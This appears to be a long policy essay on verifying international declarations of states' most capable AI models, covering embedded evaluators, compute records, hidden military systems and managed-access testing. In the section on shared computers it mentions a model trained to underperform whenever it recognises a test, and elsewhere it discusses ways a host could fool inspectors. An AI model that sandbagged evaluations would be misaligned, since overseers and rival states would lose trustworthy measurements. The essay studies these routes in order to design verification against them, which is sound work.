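An evaluator who stays at a company is more likely to notice a new model than one who visits for a few weeks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

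In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes US legislation with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on the speed of AI-driven research, and a wider effort to pace development.

Staff usually want to work with the best model available to them, so a resident who shares their tools for months should see most new models come into use. A resident would be much less likely to see models used only by a small team working on separate computers. Residents would also need a standing instruction to record the company's best model in each area, and the right to report it to their own government without redactions. Under the present arrangement, they assess risk, and Anthropic can require some redactions.

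A rival state might not trust evaluators invited by the other side's companies. It could ask to inspect the evaluators' records under managed access, where rules protect trade secrets while inspectors check an agreed question. For example, inspectors might compare the evaluators' dated notes on which models were in use with the declared list, without learning how the company trained any of them.

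Residents could also check how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing these shares. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13–20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute and AI-driven research took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

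Percentages alone are too coarse to reveal a missing model. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 of the chips described earlier, at 40% utilisation. In a week, the chips perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so one percentage point is 2.4 × 10²³. That is more than twice what the hypothetical defence ministry used to fine-tune the country's best cyberattack model, and rounding could hide it.

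The underlying records would be more useful. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job and record the model's name whenever a job runs a model to serve customers, help staff or monitor other systems. An auditor could extract the names and ask for the score of any model missing from the declaration. If the log is complete, it should include any model in regular use, though it might not yet include one that has just finished training.

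### Developers that a government may overlook

Even with perfect access to the best-known laboratories, an official would have many other possible developers to check. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Most of the remaining compute may not be used for frontier training, but an official can't assume that none of it is.

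Small firms are the easiest to miss, and SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from the internal-use summaries. California's legislature recognised in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might be needed.

Trading firms might also develop advanced models, because they buy AI chips and hire people who know how to use them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. An official who looked only at companies that sold AI products would have missed DeepSeek in its early days.

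A cloud tenant may own no chips. The cloud company knows who rents its machines and for how long, but it may not know what the tenant is training. Fine-tuning with 10²³ operations takes about 71,000 chip-hours on the chips described earlier, or roughly a month on 100 chips. If cloud companies had to report only tenants using thousands of chips, they would miss a project of this size. A lower threshold would bring in many irrelevant tenants, so officials could first send tenants a short questionnaire and follow up with those who mention training or fine-tuning.

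Cloud companies also run other developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is unclear whether to count this compute as the developer's. If a government doesn't settle this, it could count the same compute twice, or miss it because each company assumed the other had reported it.

Subsidiaries create a similar problem, because the parent may think the subsidiary has answered. New York's register will help somewhat, since private developers must name everyone who owns at least 5%. The government could use those names to trace related companies and require the parent to answer for the whole group.

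### When a model turns out to be missing

If the checking state discovers a model that its rival left off the list, the rival's government may have hidden it, the company may have hidden it from the government, or nobody may have asked about it. These explanations should affect the checking state's trust differently.

Honest ignorance is quite likely, because today's rules leave large gaps around unreleased models. If officials never contacted the developer, and it gives a full answer once they do, the checking state should mainly doubt how well the officials searched. One missing biology start-up, for example, suggests that there may be similar omissions, but it is little evidence that the large laboratories' entries are inaccurate. The immediate military danger may also be smaller, because a government can't order its forces to use a model it doesn't know about, though that could change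 as soon as it finds out.

A company might conceal a model to protect trade secrets or avoid regulation. The best evidence that it had deceived its own government would be a false answer to a clear question from officials. The checking state should then distrust the company's other answers and look again at companies with similar motives. It should also watch how the government responds, since prompt disclosure, a serious penalty and a new search would all suggest that officials had been deceived. A serious penalty would have to be much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

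Deliberate concealment by the state is the most damaging, because it casts doubt on every entry that depends on the government's word. Evidence of it might include a government contract for the concealed model, use by officials, or a government test. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. The US government could hardly claim not to know about a model that had gone through such a test.

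A government that wants to hide a model can try to make the omission look like one of the more innocent cases. It might blame the company, or avoid asking so that it can later say it didn't know. Deliberately failing to ask should count heavily against the government, especially if the developer was well known and a letter would have been enough to find out.

The two states could make false excuses harder by making any later change to the record detectable. On the day of the declaration, the declaring state would give its rival a digital fingerprint of the file containing its questions and the companies' answers. The rival couldn't read the file from the fingerprint. If a dispute arose later, the state could show the relevant pages under managed access, and the fingerprint would confirm that nobody had changed the file since the declaration. This would establish what the government had asked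 and what the company had answered, but not whether the answer was true.

### Compiling the list

A declaring state could use the following procedure.

1. **Give one office the power to ask.** The law should cover released and unreleased models, with no minimum company size or training compute. Companies may keep secrets from the public, but not withhold a model's existence or score from this office.

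2. **Find the developers.** The office combines company registers with records of chip buyers and cloud tenants, then adds parents and subsidiaries. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department maintain visibility into sales of US chips, which would help here. Officials should record why they removed any name.

3. **Ask everyone the same question.** Each developer names its best system in every agreed area, including unfinished, fine-tuned and unrestricted versions, and lists large training runs in progress. A company with nothing to report must say so and sign the answer. Silence doesn't count as a no.

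4. **Keep a dated history.** The rival may choose the declaration date afterwards, so companies need to record when each new model becomes their best. They report a new leader within two weeks.

5. **Check the answers against working records.** Auditors compare them with computing logs, internal test results and the models available in staff tools. They start with the largest developers and a random sample of the rest, including some that reported nothing.

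6. **Test the leading candidates.** The office tests the few highest-scoring systems in each area under the agreed conditions. It needs little technical detail about the others, which should make companies less reluctant to report them.

7. **Allow early corrections.** For 30 days a company can add a forgotten model without a fine, unless it lied on purpose. The government passes the correction to its rival and searches for similar omissions.

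In the earlier example, step 3 would add Company W's internal model and the model that Company X trained abroad to the list. Cloud records might lead officials to Company Y. The defence ministry's system would still be missing unless the office could also question the armed forces.

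## Including classified military and intelligence systems

The office compiling a country's list would have to question generals and intelligence chiefs as well as companies. Neither the United States nor China publishes an inventory of its classified AI systems. But contracts, official memos and procurement notices indicate roughly where such systems come from, and most of the known ones began as commercial models.

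### American systems

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, mostly adapts models that companies have built. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will deploy their AI on its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The department announced the agreements on 1 May 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Anthropic is not among the eight, although its Claude models were the first on those networks. The company had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it in February.

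The dispute showed how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had by then moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. If the Pentagon had owned a stronger model, losing Claude should have mattered less, though a very secret model might not have been available for everyday work.

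Military staff can also use special versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on an internal platform, as the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* explains. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, summarising a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, describes a Pentagon plan for companies to train copies of their models on classified data in a secure data centre. According to The Decoder, models could until then read classified material but not learn from it, and the Pentagon meant to try the method on unclassified data first.

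The Pentagon may also want models that refuse less. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause comes from a draft and is not in the final contract. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

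Companies are building classified computing for the government too. The cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos will run an AI cloud inside secure data centres for US intelligence and defence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon has announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*).

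The government also owns machines that could train a large model. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that runs classified nuclear weapons simulations, has more than 40,000 AI-capable chips, each with about the same theoretical peak speed as the chips described earlier. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half months. The laboratory would have to put its weapons work aside, and a machine built for simulation might not reach 40%. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a lack of chips alone would not stop the US government from training a strong model in secret.

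An official preparing a declaration could start with the Pentagon's records. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to track and rank AI projects across the department, including some in a classified annex, and to report progress every month. That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged it to tell the public as much as its predecessor did, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office's internal ranking would probably miss projects at agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

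### Chinese systems

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also seems to rely on companies. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA had published over three years and found requests for systems using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. To their knowledge, as of April 2026, China's commercial laboratories, not its government, were building the country's most capable models.

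Some of the requests concern cyberattacks. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models, with functions including "intelligent attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools within six months of 2025, and private firms won most of the contracts. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA could modify one without telling the company. The company could then answer every question from the declaring office honestly and still leave out the modified model.

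The PLA's known chip requests are small. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which are similar to the chips described earlier, for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen H100s would take about 500 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but only about six months to do the 10²³ that the hypothetical defence ministry used for fine-tuning.

These documents only cover what the PLA buys openly, and it would have little reason to advertise purchases for a secret programme. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) also draws on published requests, from 2023 and 2024. One hint of greater ambition is a December 2024 patent application, found by the security company Recorded Future (2025), in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training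 a military model on data from spies, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The application shows interest in such a model, but not that anyone has built one.

### Would a secret military model be the strongest?

A military could remove a model's refusals and use the model before its public release. Either step would give the military a more capable system than the public chatbots. But it wouldn't have a more capable system than the best declared one if companies declare their internal models and unrestricted copies, as the earlier wording of the claim requires.

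The US military may get new models later than the companies' own staff. The Department of War wants to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release, but by then the developer may have a better one internally. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with the unclassified platform, so the remark is weak evidence about the most secret programmes, but it does suggest that procurement and security rules can cancel out some of a military's advantages.

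Classified data could be a more serious advantage. An intelligence agency may have details of unpublished software flaws, working attack tools and records of past break-ins that no company has. It could post-train a commercial model on them, and the gains in hacking ability might be large because software can check automatically whether an attack succeeded. But training on attack tools would improve the model's general reasoning much less, and training on battlefield reports would not obviously help it design a pathogen.

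A government that wanted to lead in everything would have to outdo the companies at their main business. The companies employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models, and they spend far more than governments do on training them. The Department of War's strategy is to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI rather than match that spending. A separate government project might also lack the research speed-up that Anthropic gets from its own AI, unless the project already had models about as good.

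A military model that outperforms the companies' models at everything seems unlikely for now in either country, but one that leads only in cyberattack is quite plausible. This judgement would change if a government took over a leading laboratory, or if a company handed over its best model and kept no copy.

Even an accurate score on the agreed test might understate the threat from a military model. A model that has learned the layout of a rival's power grid is more dangerous to that grid, but may do no better against the invented networks in the test.

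### Four ways to treat secret systems

In the earlier example, the best company model scores 80 on the cyberattack test. With a margin of 5, any system scoring above 85 makes the claim false, and the defence ministry's secret system scores 88. The table shows how four approaches would deal with that system.

| Approach | What the checking state learns | What the host reveals | How the host could cheat |
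|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude secret systems openly | Companies' best is 80; the military's best is unknown | That it has left out secret systems | Put a company's best model under a military contract |
| State only that no secret system exceeds the declared best | Little from a signature; a refusal to sign would suggest a stronger system | Nothing about any particular system | Lie, or pick a signer who doesn't know |
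| Have a cleared national body run the tests and report pass or fail | That something scores above 85, if the body is honest and saw it | One fact in each area | Hide the system from the body, or order a false pass |
| Allow managed access on mutually secured computers | Whether the model presented scores above 85 | That the model exists, and perhaps its rough size | Present a weaker model |

An open exclusion is the easiest to agree on, because the military doesn't have to show anyone anything. But the exclusion could grow. If a military contract were enough to exempt a model, all eight companies in the May agreements might take their best models off the list. The exclusion should cover only the military's own copy, and the company should still have to declare the original. An adapted system could then outperform the best declared model only because of what the military had added. A model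 the government trained from scratch would remain entirely hidden.

A statement that no secret system exceeds the declared best would cover more, but the checking state would have little reason to believe it. Suppose the checking state sees a 30% chance that a stronger secret system exists. If a government with such a system would sign four times out of five, and one without it would always sign, a signature lowers that chance only to about 26%. The signer may also be honestly wrong, because only a few people know about each secret programme. In China, the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so a civilian minister could not vouch for them. The signer needs the power to question every programme, so in both countries it would probably have to be the president or someone with the president's written authority.

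A national body of officials with security clearance could run the agreed tasks on every system they could find in each classified network, and report only a pass or fail for each area. This would at least make the government search properly. The Top Secret assessments of Anthropic's models show that such testing is possible, though China might first have to create such a body. The checking state would still be relying on its rival's word that the tests took place, so this approach does more to prevent honest mistakes than lies.

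Even a pass-or-fail result could reveal too much if the rival could ask again with a different limit. Each answer can halve the range of possible scores, so seven answers would be enough to identify a whole-number score between 1 and 100. The limit should always be the declared best score plus the margin, and the rival should not be able to choose it.

A fail doesn't have to mean the state has broken the agreement. Before signing, it could add a row to the list that reads "government system, cyberattack, 88". That would make the claim true for cyberattack without revealing who owns the system or how it works.

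### Testing a secret model on a shared computer

Of the four approaches, only managed access gives the checking state its own evidence.

1. The two states buy more identical computers than they need. They choose a few at random for the test, and experts from both sides take the others apart to look for tampering.
2. Each side seals the chosen computers so that the other cannot open them unnoticed.
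3. The host loads its secret model, and the checking state loads test tasks that the host hasn't seen. A program that both sides have approved runs the test.
4. After a fixed time, the computer displays a pass or fail and nothing else. The fixed time keeps the model's speed secret.
5. The two sides keep a digital fingerprint of the model and destroy the computers' memory together.

Two rivals would struggle to agree on hardware that neither could secretly control. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc could build the secure enclosure around the other's AI chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other could not defeat. Alternatively, each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. For a shared test, the rivals could put one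 bloc's enclosure inside the other's, because the host wants to protect its model and the checking state wants to protect its tasks.

Aarne and Petrie also propose taking a random sample of finished devices for close inspection. If inspectors sample one in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. But a single tampered device may be enough to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it. A shared test needs few computers, so the two states can inspect a much larger share of them. If they buy 20, use 2 and take 18 apart, a single tampered computer has a 90% chance of being among the 18, though inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

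Confirming that the host has presented the right model is harder. The defence ministry could present a model that scores 80 and withhold one that scores 88. It could also train its best model to do badly whenever it recognises a test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest confirming that the tested code and weights match those used in training or deployment. For a military system, inspectors would have to take fingerprints of the code and weights on the computers that soldiers use, and even then they could check only the sites they knew about. Managed access can therefore give good evidence about a secret model that the host presents, but much weaker evidence that there isn't another.

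Neither state could rely on this method soon. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues say that small, mutually secured clusters still need to be built.

### What nuclear safeguards agreements allow

States have already negotiated rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets, as part of nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access but lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. The host might cover equipment or close off a room. Inspectors must still be able to do the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

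The US version, in force since 2009, adds a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from associated places and information. The United States may offer managed access instead, but doesn't have to. Ordinary managed access should still let inspectors answer their question, but the exclusion can keep them out of the building.

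The American exclusion did limited damage because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA was not trying to show otherwise. Copying it in a capability declaration would leave out much more of what matters, because the rival most wants to know about the strongest military system. The model protocol gives no such exclusion to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. China, another recognised nuclear power, accepted a narrower protocol that mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

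An older clause, in the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, may be a better model. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, but doesn't have to reveal classified details of the military activity. An AI exclusion could likewise require the state to declare how many AI chips it reserves for secret work. At 40% utilisation, 500 of the chips described earlier could do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and 50,000 could do about 6 × 10²⁶. With 500 chips, a secret first-stage run at 10²⁶ operations would be impractical, but a fine-tuning project would not. The checking state would also have to test whether the declared number was true.

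### Is an admitted gap better than a false claim?

One objection to open exclusions is that they leave out the systems a rival fears most, so the rest of the declaration hardly matters. This is largely right for cyberattack, the area where a military model is most likely to lead. It is less convincing for biology or all-round ability, because the strongest systems there are probably in companies and the list would still be informative.

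A state could do more harm by falsely claiming that its declaration covers every system than by openly excluding classified ones. The rival would prepare for too weak a system and, once it found out, might also distrust the entries for companies' models. If the state had openly excluded classified systems, the rival would know to plan for something stronger, and finding a secret military system would not contradict the declaration.

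But this defence of exclusions holds only if the state would otherwise lie. A state that could truthfully include its secret systems might exclude them just to avoid the effort, and its rival could not tell which reason it had. The two states should therefore allow exclusions only in particular areas. They have a plausible reason to exclude cyberattack, since both prepare for it and keep their methods secret. Their reason to exclude biology is much weaker, because both have renounced biological weapons under the 1972 convention.

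For now, the best compromise is probably to openly exclude secret systems from the cyberattack claim, declare how many chips those systems use, and have a national body test their biology capabilities. In the example, the official would declare that the best company system scores 80 at cyberattack and state that military systems might score higher. The ministry's system scores 35 at biology, so it would pass the national body's test.

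## How much hidden computing would be enough to matter

A declared count of secret chips is useful only if the checking state knows how many chips would be a problem. Nuclear inspectors use a similar threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear weapon. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms. Inspectors design their checks to have a good chance of detecting a loss of that size, and accept that they may miss a few grams.

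The AI equivalent would be the smallest amount of compute that could produce an undeclared model stronger than the declared ones, but this amount is much less stable. Critics have argued that 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high a threshold because a skilled designer could build a weapon with less, but the physics of plutonium doesn't change from year to year. The compute needed for a stronger model depends on how good the declared models are, how good the hidden project's methods are, and how much of the work the project can take from someone else.

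### From operations to chips

For a model trained from scratch, the calculation is simple:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × training time)

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation does 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10²⁶ operations over that period therefore needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts.

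That is a lot of electricity to hide, but 32,000 chips are a tiny part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 is roughly as fast as the chip in this example, so the run would need 0.16% of that supply, or just under 2% of the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, the run would now need about 0.05% of it.

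The number of chips needed also depends on how well the project uses them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its cost estimates on 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which typically doubles a chip's peak speed compared with 16-bit. On those assumptions, about 13,000 chips could finish the run. A badly managed project with 20% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic would need 64,000. A cautious state checking a rival's declaration should plan for a competent rival and treat 32,000 as a middling estimate, not a minimum.

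### Better algorithms and a moving target

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a common scale, like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a score that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two.

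An older projection by CNAS, a US think tank, gives a slower fall. It has the cost of a given level of capability dropping about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, the chip count would be about 8,000 after one year and 2,000 after two. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, so an estimate from December 2025 may already be too low.

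The figure of 900 is probably too optimistic for the hidden project, because many improvements work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves only about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A project that uses such improvements to shrink its training run therefore loses some of the benefit.

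A more serious problem with the calculation is that it holds the target still. A hidden model has to beat the declared best on the date of the declaration, and the declared developers are improving their methods too. Suppose a model's score rises with its effective compute, meaning the operations used multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The hidden model wins if

hidden compute × hidden efficiency > declared compute × declared efficiency

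If both projects use equally good methods, the hidden project needs as much compute as the declared leader, however quickly the field is advancing. The sixfold figure matters only when one project's methods are ahead of the other's. The next table assumes that the declared leader used 10²⁶ operations and that both runs take 90 days.

| Hidden project's methods | Chips needed to match the declared leader |
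|---|---|
| Six months behind | 79,000 |
| Level | 32,000 |
| Two months ahead | 24,000 |
| Six months ahead | 13,000 |
| A year ahead | 5,400 |

A government project would struggle to get six months ahead of the companies. A secret team inside a leading company would have a better chance, because it could use everything the company knew without sharing its own discoveries.

A hidden project could also gain if the declared frontier stalled. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay the first-stage training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. If every declared developer stopped improving for six weeks and a hidden project didn't, the compute it needed would fall by about a fifth. After a year's pause it would fall to a sixth of the original amount. Under an agreement to slow down, the compute needed to cheat would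 therefore fall every month, and the checking state would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict algorithm research as well as compute. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor training above 10²², and allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s could do about 5 × 10²² operations in 90 days and would need five years to reach 10²⁴. These limits are the closest thing in the verification literature to a significant quantity for AI, but they are meant to stop progress everywhere. If declared developers were still training far larger models, a model trained from scratch on 16 chips would be far less capable than the best declared model.

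A hidden project could not save many chips by running them for longer. If it fixes its methods when training starts, a run lasting T years finishes with methods T years out of date, so its effective compute is proportional to T × 6⁻ᵀ. This peaks at about 0.56 years, or 204 days. A run of that length could match the declared leader with about 25,000 chips, which is less than a quarter below the 90-day figure, while a two-year run would need about 92,000. Ninety days is therefore a reasonable basis for the calculation, although a project that updated its methods partway through could do somewhat better.

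### Frontier models smaller than expected

All of this starts from a declared leading model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less, many of them considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms, not extra compute. McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

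Anthropic hasn't published exact computing totals, but in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Anthropic spent $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, it bought 15 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 7,000 chips running for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it suggests that a checking state looking only for runs of 10²⁶ operations would have missed one of the best models of early 2025.

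Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any single model, even with no limit on the pace of its research. But compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A hidden project would need chips only for the final training run if its government could order companies to hand over their methods. If it had to discover its own methods, it would also need chips for research and would be easier to find.

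### Similar first-stage models, very different scores

Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. The best evidence comes from the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported OpenAI's as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next in a text. Lower is better, since a log-perplexity of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and 0.761 to about 47%.

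The losses below are for code from OpenAI's own codebase, and the scores are on Anthropic's index. 机器之心 gives both sets of figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a lower loss, but scored 12 points lower. A search for OpenAI's largest first-stage training run at the time might have found GPT-4.5 and missed o3.

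The same thing happens on a smaller scale at Anthropic. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5, released in September, had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored higher, at 177.4.

Over longer periods the effect can be very large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's first-stage models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

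Pachocki puts more weight on the first stage, arguing that the other techniques mostly harness intelligence the model gained by learning to predict text. The 2026 figures give this view some support. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small, so the exact ratio may be unreliable. But if first-stage models are now improving this quickly, a hidden project that kept post-training an old model would soon fall behind.

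A government can restart its hidden project from its companies' newest model as soon as they finish it, so faster progress in the first stage also gives the hidden project a better starting point. Faster progress would be reassuring if the hidden project had to keep using an old model.

The checking state shouldn't ask for losses instead of scores. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because nobody buys a model for its loss. Losses from different companies also aren't comparable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token without making the models any better (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

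### Cheaper ways to get a stronger model

The most worrying route is further post-training of a declared model. The hidden project starts with the country's best system and needs computing only for the improvement. That amount is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish how much computing they use for post-training. For most of the 2026 Claude models, the figure of 10²⁶ operations gives only an upper limit on post-training, because it includes earlier training as well.

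DeepSeek is a rare exception. In 2025 it reported that turning its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model, took about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same peak speed as the chips in the earlier calculation. That is equivalent to running 68 chips for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, which is generous for reinforcement learning, they would do about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 5% of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for R1 in total.

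Other models would not necessarily improve as much with 68 chips. V3 had received little training in reasoning, so the first round had an unusually large effect. Today's leading models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic runs thousands of different training environments, according to 机器之心. Beating such a model at everything would probably take far more compute and a large staff to design the tasks. Beating it in one area where its developer hasn't tried hard could take much less, especially for an intelligence agency with its own data on software flaws. The hypothetical defence ministry's 10²³ operations, or 32 chips for 90 days, are low but not absurd for that purpose.

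Distillation can take even less computing. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this takes 2 × 10²¹ operations. Training an existing model of 30 billion parameters on those answers takes another 1.8 × 10²¹. Sixteen chips could do both in a week at 40% utilisation, but writing the answers would probably use the chips less efficiently, which would extend the total to two or three weeks.

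But a model distilled from a state's declared best will usually be somewhat weaker than the original, so the state's claim will remain true. Distillation is a bigger danger when the original belongs to someone else. A state whose companies are behind could train a secret model on the outputs of a better foreign one and overtake its own declared best with very little compute. The leading state has no better model to learn from, so the checking state should worry about this route mostly when its rival is behind.

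A state that steals the weights of a rival's best model needs no compute to train it, only enough chips to run it, and a search for large training runs would not reveal the theft. The checking state has the advantage of being able to test the original. If it can't rule out a theft of its own best model, it should assume that its rival has a system at least that good, whatever the rival declares.

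A state can also use more compute when it runs a declared model. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The institute's March 2026 results had already suggested that modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network on only 1% of attempts, each using the 10 chip-hours that the claim allows. One hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and would take an hour on 1,000 chips. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The gain is likely to be largest in areas like hacking, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

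Extra running time doesn't make the declaration false, because the claim fixes the compute for each task. But it could leave the checking state badly prepared. The simplest remedy is to report each leading model's score at several limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 chip-hours per task. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the checking state will know that a rival with more chips could do better.

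### What compute evidence can exclude

The next table compares these projects on the same scale, assuming 40% utilisation. The last column also assumes that the checking state has good but imperfect records of its rival's chips.

| Hidden project | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Could compute evidence exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model trained from scratch | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably |
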